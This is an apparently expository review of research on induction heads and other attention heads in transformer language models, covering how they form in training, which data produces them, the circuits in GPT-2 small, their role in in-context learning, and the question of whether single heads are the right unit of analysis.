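Gradient descent builds memories of this form. If a matrix W has to predict token k from token z, the gradient of the loss is

Σ_k E_z[(p̂(k|z) − p(k|z)) w_U(k) w_E(z)ᵀ]

where p̂ is the model's probability, p is the true one, and w_E and w_U are the input and output vectors of a token. Training subtracts the gradient, so it strengthens a pair in proportion to how much the model underestimates it. If "sat" follows "cat" 60% of the time and the model gives it 1%, the next step adds the pair with a strength proportional to 0.59.

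At the start of training, attention is nearly uniform, so the layer-1 head outputs an average over the whole context. This average predicts badly, but when a trigger has occurred before, the average always includes its successor, while other tokens are no more common than usual. The output weights can therefore learn to copy. Once they do, attending to the right token lowers the loss, so the layer-1 attention can learn to match the trigger, and then the layer-0 attention can learn its part. In a simplified setting with unlimited data, Bietti and colleagues prove that three gradient steps are enough, one on each matrix in this order.

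They also trained the model with some of the matrices frozen for the first 300 steps. Training the attention weights did not help until the output weights had learned. It was also easier to learn layer 1's attention before layer 0's than the reverse. When the model had to predict all the text, it learned ordinary bigrams before induction. Induction took longer to learn when the triggers were few, were rare characters or differed between sequences.

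### Three numbers that grow in sequence

Muşat and colleagues reached the same order with a different argument, using a simplified version of their item-and-label task. Their model places each layer's output beside the earlier vectors instead of adding it to them, so different kinds of information never overlap. If each vector has D entries, the model has 28D² weights. They prove that 19 numbers are enough to describe all of these weights throughout training if the weights start at zero and every step uses the average gradient over all possible data.

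The proof relies on symmetry. Rotating all the item vectors in the same way leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, so it must leave the average gradient unchanged too. The only matrices that no rotation changes are multiples of the identity, and each of these is fixed by one number. (Blocks of weights that handle position need two.)

Only three of the 19 numbers became large, and a model in which only these three could change learned in almost the same way. Of the three, γ controls copying by the second head, β controls how that head matches the query to the stored item, and α makes each label attend to the item just before it, as a previous-token head would.

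With N pairs in the context and untrained attention, the second head averages 2N + 1 vectors, of which one is the right label. For ten pairs, the label contributes 1/21 of the average, so the gradient on γ is proportional to 1/N. The gradient on β is weaker, at 1/N², because the first head has retrieved only a small share of each item. By the time γ and β have grown, the gradient on α is strong, so α grows quickly and completes the circuit, which explains why the circuit forms suddenly. This account also predicts that doubling the number of pairs will make the circuit take about four times as long to form, and training runs showed the same quadratic growth. The proof of these times also assumes that all inputs are perpendicular and that the query is always about the last pair.

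### Following individual heads

In both theories, previous-token attention comes last. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) describes the opposite order in a two-layer attention-only model trained on ordinary text. The model learned bigrams first, then longer phrases and skip-trigrams. Previous-token heads 0.1 and 0.4 formed next, followed by induction heads 1.6 and 1.7.

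They tracked each head with the local learning coefficient, which measures how precisely the weights must be set. Suppose a model has two weights, and the loss rises with the square of the distance from their best values. The settings that keep the increase below some limit form a disc. Halving the limit halves the disc's area, so specifying a setting takes one more bit, and the coefficient is 1. If the second weight has no effect on the loss, the disc becomes a strip. Halving the limit then shrinks the strip's width by only a factor of √2, so the coefficient is 0.5. A lower coefficient means a simpler solution. The "refined" version varies only one head's weights, or measures the loss on only one kind of text.

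The researchers estimated this quantity by making small random changes to the weights and averaging the increase in loss. Its curve over training had a similar shape for heads of the same type. In layer 1, induction heads ended with low values, and heads that had memorised many phrases ended with high ones.

The two induction heads had almost the same value at the end of training, but on computer code the value for head 1.6 was clearly higher. Removing head 1.6 mainly hurt predictions of repeated patterns with punctuation and special characters. On code, its curve also turned and peaked several thousand steps later than the curve for head 1.7. Measuring the in-context gain that remained after removing one head ranked the two in the same order. In this model, the two heads formed at different times, even though the average loss seems to show a single event.

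The training text probably explains why the order differs from what the theories predict. In the theoretical tasks, attending to the previous token is useful only for induction, so it doesn't reduce the loss until the rest of the circuit works. In ordinary text, it also helps to predict common phrases. Wang and colleagues found that the heads that later became previous-token heads were already helping with simple phrases at step 8,500 of 50,000.

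Their results also give some support to a shared cause. While the induction heads were forming, K-composition was also increasing between other heads in the two layers. Some of those heads came to jointly process nested brackets, so the model was learning to combine its layers for more than induction.

The estimates have a theoretical weakness because the method assumes the model is at a minimum of the loss, which is unlikely in the middle of training. The researchers trust the ranking of heads more than the estimated values.

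### Batch size and context length

The window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens is specific to the models of Olsson and colleagues. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained models with different batch sizes (B, the number of texts per update) and context lengths (C, in tokens). They found that induction heads begin to form after about

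e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

training tokens. The formula gives these predictions:

| Texts per update | Context length | Updates | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 46 million |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,800 | 60 million |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 410 million |

The formula's predictions correlated with observations at 0.986, and model size made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion parameters. The formula is less accurate for the small models of Olsson and colleagues, which had a context of 8,192 tokens and about a million tokens per update. It predicts about 0.4 billion tokens for them, but the observed figure was 1 to 3 billion. Their slow learning-rate warm-up is one possible reason.

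In this formula, heads form after fewer updates when the context is longer, while Muşat and colleagues predict that they take more. In their theory, every update uses the average over all possible data, so a longer context only adds wrong labels to choose from. In language training, a longer context also adds tokens to each update and contains more repeated phrases. Aoyama and colleagues make a similar point about Zucchet and colleagues, who found that longer contexts delayed learning on an artificial recall task.

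### Which texts produce induction heads?

Aoyama and colleagues also generated text with controlled amounts of repetition. They varied how often token A recurs after an earlier pair A B (the frequency), and how often B then follows A again (the reliability). Lowering either could stop induction heads from forming, but reliability mattered more. With a frequency of 0.3 and a reliability of 0.1, 3% of tokens completed a repeated pair, and no induction heads formed. With the values swapped, the share was still 3%, but induction heads formed.

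Repetition alone did not produce these heads, as measured by the prefix-matching score. In text where each token was independent of the one before, apart from the repeats the researchers added, no head scored high even at the highest repetition rates. Near the boundary, the heads formed only if the text also had groups of similar words and a few very common words among many rare ones, as natural language does.

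Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, looked for the texts in real training data that cause these heads to form. They used influence functions, which use gradients to estimate how much each training example changes a chosen measurement, in this case how well a particular head works. They then retrained Pythia models of 14 to 160 million parameters with the most influential examples, at most 10% of the total, either removed or repeated. Removing them delayed or weakened the heads, and repeating them made the heads form sooner. Removing or repeating random examples had almost no effect.

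Many of the most influential examples were repetitive LaTeX, XML and code, and some were meaningless strings such as "AczgAczgAczg". However, these examples were spread evenly through training, and induction scores kept rising even when the researchers masked 95% of the examples in the window. The final scores were also similar whether they had removed or repeated the influential texts. Chen and colleagues conclude that the heads build up steadily over many texts, and that repetitive texts mainly change how fast this happens.

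A head start in induction may not last either. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) reports that a preliminary round of training on natural language reduced perplexity, the exponential of the loss, by 45% after 10 million words of main training, but by only 1% after 300 million words. Most of the early benefit came from one induction circuit. Transplanting that circuit into an untrained model recovered about 80% of the benefit at 30 million words.

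### In-context learning without the phase change

Chen and colleagues found that the in-context gain rose and fell with the induction heads, and call this direct causal evidence that the heads produce in-context learning. But they acknowledge that something else could have affected both. Removing repetitive texts also removes whatever else a model might learn from them.

More basically, it is unclear what the gain measures. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained a model with a billion parameters without rewarding it for copying. Their method, HAPAX, leaves a token out of the loss if it completes a pair that has already occurred. In "the cat sat while the cat slept", the second "cat" is left out because "the cat" has already occurred, but "slept" still counts. This excluded 31.7% of all tokens.

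After 5,000 steps, the HAPAX model continued repeated random sequences correctly 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for an ordinary model. A model trained with the same number of tokens left out at random scored 93.5%, so a general loss of training signal did not cause the drop. The HAPAX model had fewer and weaker induction heads and showed no sudden change.

The HAPAX model still learned from examples in its prompt. The researchers tested 34 tasks that require more than repeating earlier text, such as giving Egypt's capital after seeing those of Greece and China. The ordinary model averaged 20.6% and the HAPAX model 19.5%. In some tasks, one of the examples happened to share the right answer. When the researchers excluded such examples, the ordinary model scored 15.1% and the HAPAX model 22.1%, and both models acquired the ability at about the same time.

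They then recalculated the in-context gain using only tokens that induction could not predict, and the ordinary model's sudden improvement disappeared. The phase change is well established for the score that Olsson and colleagues used, but that score mostly reflects copying. Chen and colleagues' result has the same limitation because they used nearly the same score. *Understanding AI from the Inside* still gives the usual account, in which induction heads appear abruptly and in-context learning improves sharply at the same time.

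The HAPAX experiment doesn't show what a model with no induction heads would do, because some copying survived. Its main comparison also used one training run of each kind, and accuracy was low in both.

### How induction can fade

Induction can also disappear with further training. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, trained a two-layer attention-only model on pictures of handwritten characters. Each context contained two labelled characters and then a third to label, which always matched one of the two. Characters kept the same labels throughout training, so the model could either copy the label from the context or gradually memorise each character's label.

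At first, the model copied labels from the context. Later it combined copying with memorisation, looking in the context for the label it had memorised. To test this, the researchers swapped the two labels in the context. Early in training, the model gave the label shown beside the matching character, but by the end of training it gave the label it had memorised.

The heads in layer 1 hardly changed during this switch. When the researchers put the final layer 1 weights into earlier versions of the model, those versions behaved as before. The change was in layer 0, where previous-token heads began attending to the current token instead. A label's position then no longer contained information about the character before it, so the later heads could only match the label itself.

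Singh and colleagues argue that the two methods help each other as well as compete, because both use the same layer-1 heads. In this setting, induction could not form quickly on its own and depended on the slow growth of the method that later replaced it. However, induction persisted when the character to be labelled was the same drawing as the one in the context, rather than another drawing of the same character.

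## Do the same heads appear in larger models, and what do they do there?

Previous-token, duplicate-token and induction heads all appear in larger models, and researchers have found induction heads in models with billions of parameters. In larger models, these three kinds of head are often parts of longer circuits, and some induction heads match by meaning or by wider context instead of by a single token. Induction heads clearly help large models continue repeated text. Researchers disagree about whether they also drive learning from examples in a prompt, and the most careful comparison so far suggests that other heads matter more.

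### The first searches of public models

Tom Lieberum applied Olsson and colleagues' behavioural definition of induction heads to public models and reported the results in a comment published with their paper. He found candidate induction heads in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, mostly from the middle layers onwards. Two examples are head 21.20 in GPT-2 XL and head 12.0 in GPT-Neo 2.7B. When a text repeated the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, almost every token in the second copy attended to the token that had followed it in the first.

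In *Induction Mosaic*, Nanda extended the search to about 40 open models, including his own toy models. He used EasyTransformer (now TransformerLens) to score every head for prefix matching on repeated random tokens. The survey is good evidence that the attention pattern is widespread, but it doesn't measure copying, so it can't distinguish induction heads from anti-induction heads.

Some heads in large models pass the test on random tokens and also do something more abstract. In a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters, Olsson and colleagues found an induction head that helps with translation. Given the same passage in English, French and German, it attends to the word in an earlier version that corresponds to the next word in the current one. They tested another head on a list in which each line had two words, such as a month and an animal, and a number for that combination of categories.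 At "January bird" it attended mainly to "April fish" and not to "grey bird", which shares a word with it. On a range of similar problems, about 65% of its attention went to the correct positions.

The researchers suggested that such heads use the same mechanism as simple induction heads but match and copy more abstract features. They could not confirm this from the weights of a large model with MLPs. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) distinguishes a route that copies token by token from one that copies by meaning.

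### Twenty-six heads for one task

Adhikari's toy model needed only two heads to identify indirect objects, but it was trained only on that task. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found that GPT-2 small, which was trained on general web text, uses a circuit of 26 heads for the same task. Redwood Research published the code in its own copy of EasyTransformer.

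One test sentence is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The right name's logit was higher by 3.56 on average, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

The circuit finds the name that occurs twice, steers attention away from it and copies the other name:

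| Kind of head | Heads | Position | Attends to | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | First "John" | The token before "went" was "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 3.0 | Second "John" | First "John" | "John" is a repeat, and where the first one was |
| Induction | 5.5, 6.9 | Second "John" | "went" | The same information, by another route |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Final "to" | Second "John" | Less attention to "John" |
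| Name-mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Final "to" | "Mary" | A higher logit for "Mary" |

The S stands for "subject", here John. On their own, the induction heads would predict "went" after the second "John", since "went" followed the first. Their role in this circuit is unusual because the S-inhibition heads use the induction heads' output to tell that "John" has occurred before, and where.

The 26 heads include a third duplicate-token head, 0.10, and two more induction heads, 5.8 and 5.9, all with less distinct attention patterns. Of the other ten, two lower the logit of the right name and eight are backups.

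### How the researchers found each class

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits using path patching. For each sentence, they made a second version with three unrelated names, so no name was repeated. Then, one head at a time, they patched in the head's output from the second version and measured how the logit difference changed.

The researchers first patched the direct path from each head to the logits. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 lowered the logit difference most. On average, these heads gave 0.59 of their attention to the right name. To check whether these heads copy names in general, the researchers applied each head's OV circuit to individual names. The input name was among the top five logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

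The next patches went into the name-mover heads' queries and identified the four S-inhibition heads. Patching all four together made the name-mover heads attend more to "John" and less to "Mary". These heads could be passing on the repeated name itself, or its position. The researchers separated the two possibilities by inserting S-inhibition outputs from sentences with one or both kinds of information reversed:

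| | Position correct | Position reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Name correct | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Name reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A negative number means the model gives "John" the higher logit. Both kinds of information matter, but reversing the position has the larger effect. The position seems to be relative, because the logit difference stayed the same when added text at the start of the sentence shifted both Johns without changing the distance between them.

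Patching into the S-inhibition heads' values identified the duplicate-token and induction heads. Patching into the induction heads' keys at "went" then identified previous-token heads 2.2 and 4.11, which is K-composition, as in the toy models. Because Olsson and colleagues had reported pointer arithmetic in GPT-2, the researchers also looked for heads that affected the induction heads' queries, but they found no significant effect.

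The heads' behavior matched their labels on 100 random tokens repeated once. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 had the two highest previous-token scores in the model, 5.5 and 6.9 had induction scores among the top five, and 0.1 and 3.0 were among the top three for attending to duplicates. But the researchers did not check the induction heads' weights for matching and copying, or work out how an induction head's output comes to contain a position.

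### How complete is the circuit?

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit in three ways. The first test, faithfulness, measures how well the circuit does the task alone. They replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with that head's average output over sentences with three unrelated names, which removes information about the names but keeps the grammar. The circuit still achieved 87% of the full model's logit difference.

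A faithfulness test can't detect a missing component if another component can replace it. When researchers removed all three name-mover heads from the full model, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over. They named the eight strongest of these "backup name-mover heads". A smaller, 13-head circuit without the backups shows the same weakness in the test. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than that of the 26-head circuit.

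The completeness test therefore removes the same heads from both the circuit and the full model and compares the results. If the circuit includes everything relevant, the results should stay close. They stayed close when the researchers removed random sets of heads or a whole class at once. But when the researchers searched for the most damaging sets, the gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes, so they revealed little about what the circuit was missing.

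The third test, minimality, checks whether each head is needed. Removing each head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value once the researchers had removed a suitable set of other heads. Removing whole classes of heads had a much larger effect. The circuit's logit difference fell from about 3 to 0.97 without the four induction heads, and to 1.31 without the two previous-token heads.

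The researchers left the MLPs running in all of these tests. Removing any single MLP after the first did little damage, but removing all of them made the logit difference −1.1, so the 26 heads can't do the task by themselves.

The account led to a successful prediction. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating the other name too should cause more errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle made GPT-2 small give the wrong name a higher probability 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence was about John. The researchers admit that someone could have thought of the trick without knowing the circuit.

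### Heads that work against copying

Two heads in the circuit, 10.7 and 11.10, attend to names much as the name-mover heads do, but lower those names' logits. Wang and colleagues called them negative name-mover heads and guessed that they help the model hedge its predictions. They resemble the anti-induction heads that Olsson and colleagues left unexplained.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, explained what head 10.7 does on ordinary text. After "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of GPT-2 small predict "love" again because it has just occurred. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. The head's query depends on the model's prediction so far, whereas a simple induction head's query depends on the current token.

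The weights support this. For each token in the vocabulary, the researchers gave the head a query that represented a prediction of that token, then compared the head's attention scores across the whole vocabulary. The predicted token scored highest for 95.7% of tokens. In the OV circuit, for 84.7% of tokens, the token's own logit was among the ten that fell most when the head attended to it.

To measure how much of the head's behavior this explains, they removed everything else the head does. They kept its attention only to the 5% of earlier tokens that the model predicted most strongly at that point, and kept only the part of its output that lowered the attended token's logit. This preserved 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions. Restricting only the attention preserved 95.2%, and restricting only the output preserved 81.1%, so most of the unexplained effect is in the head's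 output. They tested this on a large sample of web text, which is much broader than one kind of sentence.

Copy suppression may also explain anti-induction heads. On repeated random tokens, induction heads predict the token that followed the current one last time. A later head that attends to whatever the model is predicting will attend to that token and lower its logit. Such a head would get a high prefix-matching score without matching any prefix. In GPT-2 small, head 10.7 ranked first both for suppressing names and for suppressing repeated random tokens, and the two scores were strongly correlated among such heads in several models. McDougall and colleagues did not work out the mechanism in larger models, so the explanation is less certain there.

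The negative heads make ablation harder to interpret. When researchers remove the name-mover heads, the model predicts the name less strongly, so the negative heads suppress it less and partly offset the removal. Negative heads 10.7 and 11.10 account for 39% of the compensation that McDougall and colleagues measured. The backup heads account for much of the rest, through a different mechanism that the researchers only partly understand.

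It is also unclear why training produces such heads. They may keep the model from being overconfident. Removing the direct effect of head 10.7 changed GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. But the heads could equally have formed to correct crude copying by earlier heads, with better calibration as a side effect.

### Do induction heads drive in-context learning in large models?

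Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads play a major role in in-context learning in models of every size. They ran no ablations on large models and relied mainly on the resemblance to small ones, including the same phase change in training. Later researchers ran the ablations, but most measured few-shot learning rather than the in-context gain. In few-shot learning, a prompt gives several solved examples of a task and then a new case.

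Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, tested Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They ranked all heads by prefix matching and replaced the outputs of the top 1% (about 10 heads in Llama-3-8B and 23 in InternLM2-20B) with averages. For comparison, they removed the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

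In one task, the model had to tell letter sequences that repeat a pair, such as "X H X H", from random ones. In another, it had to tell a fruit followed by an animal from a piece of furniture followed by a profession. The labels were the meaningless words "Foo" and "Bar", so the model could learn them only from the prompt. The table gives accuracy in per cent with ten examples, where guessing would score about 50:

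| Model and task | Intact | Without top 1% | Without random 1% | Top 1% with induction attention blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, letters | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 65.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 97.3 |
| InternLM2-20B, letters | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.1 |
| InternLM2-20B, word pairs | 95.6 | 90.0 | 94.6 | 88.2 |

For the last column, Crosbie and Shutova left the heads in place but stopped them from attending to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier. This did nearly as much damage as removing the heads, and sometimes more. The word-pair task was less affected, though removing the top 3% of heads lowered Llama's accuracy to 69.4%, compared with 98.3% after removing random heads.

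Similar effects appeared on standard language tasks, measured by how much ten examples improved accuracy over none. In Llama, removing the top 1% of heads cut this improvement by 63.8% on the task of telling subjective sentences from objective ones, while removing random heads cut it by 11.8%. Hate speech detection was an exception in Llama, because removing the top heads had no more effect on that task than removing random ones.

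A second kind of head complicates these results, which seem to support the original claim. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) describes heads whose outputs represent the task itself, such as "give the plural". Adding up these outputs gives a function vector, which can make a model do the task without any examples. In the model GPT-J, the heads with the largest effect attended mostly to the answers in the examples, much as an induction head might. Only some of them also scored as induction heads on random tokens.

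In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They computed induction scores with TransformerLens. To compute a head's function-vector score, they shuffled the answers in a prompt so that its examples were useless. They then inserted the head's average output from prompts with correct examples and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

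The top 2% of heads by induction score were mostly different from the top 2% by function-vector score. Seven of the models had no overlap, and the rest had 5% to 15%. But the scores were related, since in most models the function-vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and vice versa. Removing many induction heads is therefore likely to remove some function-vector heads too.

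Yin and Steinhardt controlled for this by sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads when they removed induction heads, and sparing the top 2% of induction heads when they removed function-vector heads. They tested 19 language tasks with ten examples in each prompt. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing the remaining function-vector heads still lowered accuracy substantially, and the difference grew with model size. In the smallest model, removing either kind had similar effects.

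By contrast, in models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected the in-context gain more than removing function-vector heads did, although this difference shrank with size. The HAPAX experiment also suggested that learning from examples does not require strong induction heads, since a model with weak ones still learned.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Crosbie and Shutova did not separate induction heads from function-vector heads, so some of the heads they removed may have been doing both jobs. Blocking the induction attention doesn't separate them either, because in these tasks it also stops a head from attending to earlier labels, where function-vector heads attend. The studies also used different tasks, and spotting repeated letters may depend more on induction than naming capitals does.

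Yin and Steinhardt's control spares heads that score highly on both measures. It therefore shows that a large model can do without its other induction heads, but induction may still contribute inside the spared heads. In the Pythia models, many function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training and lost them later, while no head made the opposite change. Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that induction is a stepping stone to the more general mechanism. The original claim holds up for the in-context gain, but for few-shot learning in large models the evidence now favours function-vector heads.

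### Induction heads that use wider context

When a token has appeared several times, induction heads differ in which earlier copy they attend to most. Saanum and Schulz (2025), in *Not all induction heads are created equal*, repeated a phrase from Shakespeare's *Richard III* seven times and looked at the induction heads in layer 15 of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B. Head 15.1 attended mostly to the latest repetition, 15.6 to the first, and 15.4 to all of them about equally. When the researchers scrambled the words of the third repetition, head 15.4 almost stopped attending to it.

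*A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models* (Saanum, Demircan and colleagues, 2025) uses a harder test. For example, in a text made of the blocks "a b c", "b c a" and "c b a" in random order, "c" is followed by "a" in the second block and by "b" in the third. Matching the current token alone therefore isn't enough, and the model has to identify which block it is in. In every model tested, some induction heads in later layers learned to attend to the right block as the text went on, while those in earlier layers attended to all the candidate blocks. Removing all the induction heads reduced the 0.5- and 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models to chance performance and severely impaired the 3-billion-parameter one.

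The same difference appeared in ordinary sentences. One prompt paired San Antonio with the Alamo and San Francisco with the Golden Gate Bridge, then mentioned the Alamo again and ended with "San". Head 19.3 attended more to "Antonio" than to "Francisco", while head 2.3 attended about equally to both.

Previous-token heads seem to supply the wider context. When Saanum and colleagues removed previous-token head 13.4, induction head 14.3 still attended mostly to tokens that had followed the current one, but it almost completely lost the ability to choose the right block. If a previous-token head only copied one token, removing 13.4 should have disrupted the basic match, though other previous-token heads may have kept it working.

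The researchers propose that previous-token heads can form a chain, each passing on what an earlier one copied, as in a virtual head. Head 14.8 works more directly, attending to several preceding tokens at once, much as head 0.0 does in the toy model Farrell studied.

### A model that compresses its keys and values

Most of these findings come from models with standard attention or close variants of it. Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, computes keys and values differently. It compresses the residual stream at each position into one short vector, and every head in the layer computes its values and most of each key from that vector. The rest of each key is a separate rotary part that encodes position. This leaves the model with much less to store as it generates text.

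*Through the Bottleneck* (S, Sojitra and Chauhan, July 2026) examines a model of this kind with 114 million parameters and 24 layers of eight heads. The familiar heads appeared in the expected order, with previous-token heads in layers 1 to 5 and all five induction heads in layer 12. However, one of the three strongest previous-token heads, 10.6, was in layer 10. The strongest previous-token heads gave about 95% of their attention to the token before.

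S and colleagues suggest that induction heads gather in one layer because they can then share that layer's compressed vector. The evidence is thin because they trained only one model, once, and had no standard model of the same size trained on the same data for comparison. Induction heads can also cluster in a layer without latent attention. Saanum and Schulz found a cluster in layer 15 of Qwen2.5-1.5B, although that model has induction heads in other layers too.

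The induction labels are also less certain than the previous-token ones. The five heads scored only 0.19 to 0.25, and the researchers tested them on short passages from simple children's stories instead of the standard repeated random tokens. They also did not remove the heads to see whether the model relied on them. DeepSeek-V3, which uses the same kind of attention, is more than 5,800 times larger than the model they studied.

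## Is a single attention head the right unit to study?

A single head is a good unit for some purposes, but many heads do several unrelated things, and some behaviours come from several heads at once. A label such as "induction head" may therefore describe only part of what a head does, or only part of what produces a behaviour.

The head is the unit in all the scores and circuits described so far, including the susceptibilities. A head's label usually comes from its behavior on one kind of text, such as repeated random tokens or sentences about two people and a gift, and the head may do something else on most other text. This seems to happen even in toy models. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, for example, proposed that induction head 1.5 also does parroting.

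Conversely, several heads may share one job. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024), a study of how models recall facts, notes that many heads often seem to do the same thing on a narrow range of text. Interpretability researchers already regard single neurons as the wrong unit, and the study raises the question of whether single heads are too.

### Four heads in Claude Haiku 3.5

Anthropic's HeadVis, released in May 2026, is an interactive tool that shows what an attention head does across a large sample of text. A user can rank a model's heads by some measure, pick one, and browse the passages where it attends most strongly. The tool also splits an attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at the querying position and one at the attended position. A feature is a direction in the residual stream that represents something recognisable, such as "the current token is a line break".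 HeadVis breaks down the OV circuit in a similar way, pairing what the head reads with what it writes.

Luger and colleagues used HeadVis to study four heads in Claude Haiku 3.5. The clearest was the rhyming induction head described earlier, which attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The two features that together contributed most to its attention score were an "ea" sound at the end of a line and a line break after an "ee" sound. The OV circuit worked as it does in any induction head, reading a line break and predicting another. Only the QK circuit differed, by matching more loosely. Other induction heads in the model matched words across languages, opposites, the first items of two lists, or "aunt" with "uncle".

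An early-layer head turned out to have three unrelated behaviours. Earlier work had found that the head helps measure the width of a line of text by attending from each line break to the previous one. On a wider range of text, it also attends between the pieces of long words, for example from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". Its third behaviour is to attend from the second part of a year to the first when the tokenizer splits the year in two, as it does for 1000 to 1999. For example, 1776 becomes "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" to "1".

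The researchers took the pairs of tokens for which this head had the largest outputs and ran a principal component analysis on its queries, keys and outputs. The three behaviours formed separate clusters in each. But the researchers could recognise a behaviour without knowing exactly when it would occur. When they varied the year in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, a limit they had not seen in the attention patterns or the pairs of features.

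A head that selects answers to multiple-choice questions was harder to classify. None of its strongest examples in ordinary text were multiple-choice questions. It was also active when the model classified the sentiment of a text or continued a dialogue between two speakers. Each time, the head attended to something the model had marked as relevant and copied it. The features involved differed between cases and were nearly perpendicular in the residual stream, but the head's key weights mapped them close together. Its queries, keys and outputs formed one continuous cloud, without clusters. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that this head has a single, broad behaviour. However, they looked at only a handful of examples, and "copies whatever is relevant" is too vague to test.

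The last head attends mostly between places, people and teams. To find out what determines where it attends, the researchers wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities and said they were all in one country, although one was not. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any other city.

The head's query and key weights explain this behavior. After subtracting averages, the researchers compared the head's query for each country with its keys for cities. The cosine similarity averaged −0.47 for the country's own cities and 0.01 for cities elsewhere. A negative value lowers the attention score, so the country's own cities get less attention and the odd one out gets more. In the residual stream, countries and their own cities have a positive similarity of 0.17, so the head's query and key weights reverse the sign.

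This explanation covers only part of what the head does in ordinary text. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to "a" in "we've had a real laugh". An earlier head had attended from that "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and written features for Zambia at that position, an example of K-composition. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With 51 other African countries, the median was 0.27. The attention pattern alone could not have shown why the head attended to "a", because the word has nothing to do with Zambia.

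Luger and colleagues chose these heads because they looked interesting, so the four cases don't show how common each kind is.

### How a head can do several jobs

When a neuron in an MLP is active, it adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream. If it responds to both years and line breaks, it adds a multiple of the same vector in either case, and later layers can distinguish the two only by also using the outputs of other neurons. Using overlapping combinations of neurons to represent more features than there are neurons is called superposition.

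Each attention head in GPT-2 small can write to the residual stream in 64 independent directions, but a neuron can write in only one. In a stream of two numbers, a neuron might add (1, 1) for both years and line breaks, while a head could add (1, 0) for a year and (0, 1) for a line break. Later layers could then tell from that head alone which had occurred. Luger and colleagues conclude that a head can have several behaviours with or without superposition, whereas a neuron with several meanings always involves it.

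The difference matters when dividing a head into simpler parts. Without superposition, researchers should be able to replace the line-width head with three heads, one for each behaviour, without changing the rest of the layer. With superposition, the analysis would have to include the other heads. Luger and colleagues have not determined which case applies to the line-width head.

### Attention superposition in toy models

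In attention superposition, a layer would carry out more attention behaviours than it has heads, by spreading each behaviour over several heads. Researchers have tried to produce this in toy models.

For Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, Adam Jermyn, Chris Olah and Tom Henighan trained one-layer models on skip-trigrams that share an earlier token. For example, if 0 has appeared, the model should predict 4 after 1, and 5 after 2. One head can't do this by attending to 0, for the same reason that one-layer models make the "keep … in bay" error. When these skip-trigrams outnumbered the heads, the models spread each one over at least two heads.

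Two months later, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) reported that two heads are enough for many such skip-trigrams. One head always attends to the current token and raises the logit of the token that would complete the skip-trigram. The other attends to 0 if it is present and adds nothing; otherwise, it attends to the current token and cancels the first head's output. Suppose the first head adds 5 to the logit of 4 whenever the current token is 1. The total is then 5 + 0 = 5 if 0 has appeared, and 5 − 5 = 0 if it has not. Trained models did not separate the two roles so cleanly, but the team was no longer sure that its example was superposition.

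*An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* proposed a different task, in which the right output depends on several earlier tokens. *Gated Attention Blocks* changed the architecture to try to remove the problem, and succeeded in toy models where the heads' outputs reinforce or cancel one another.

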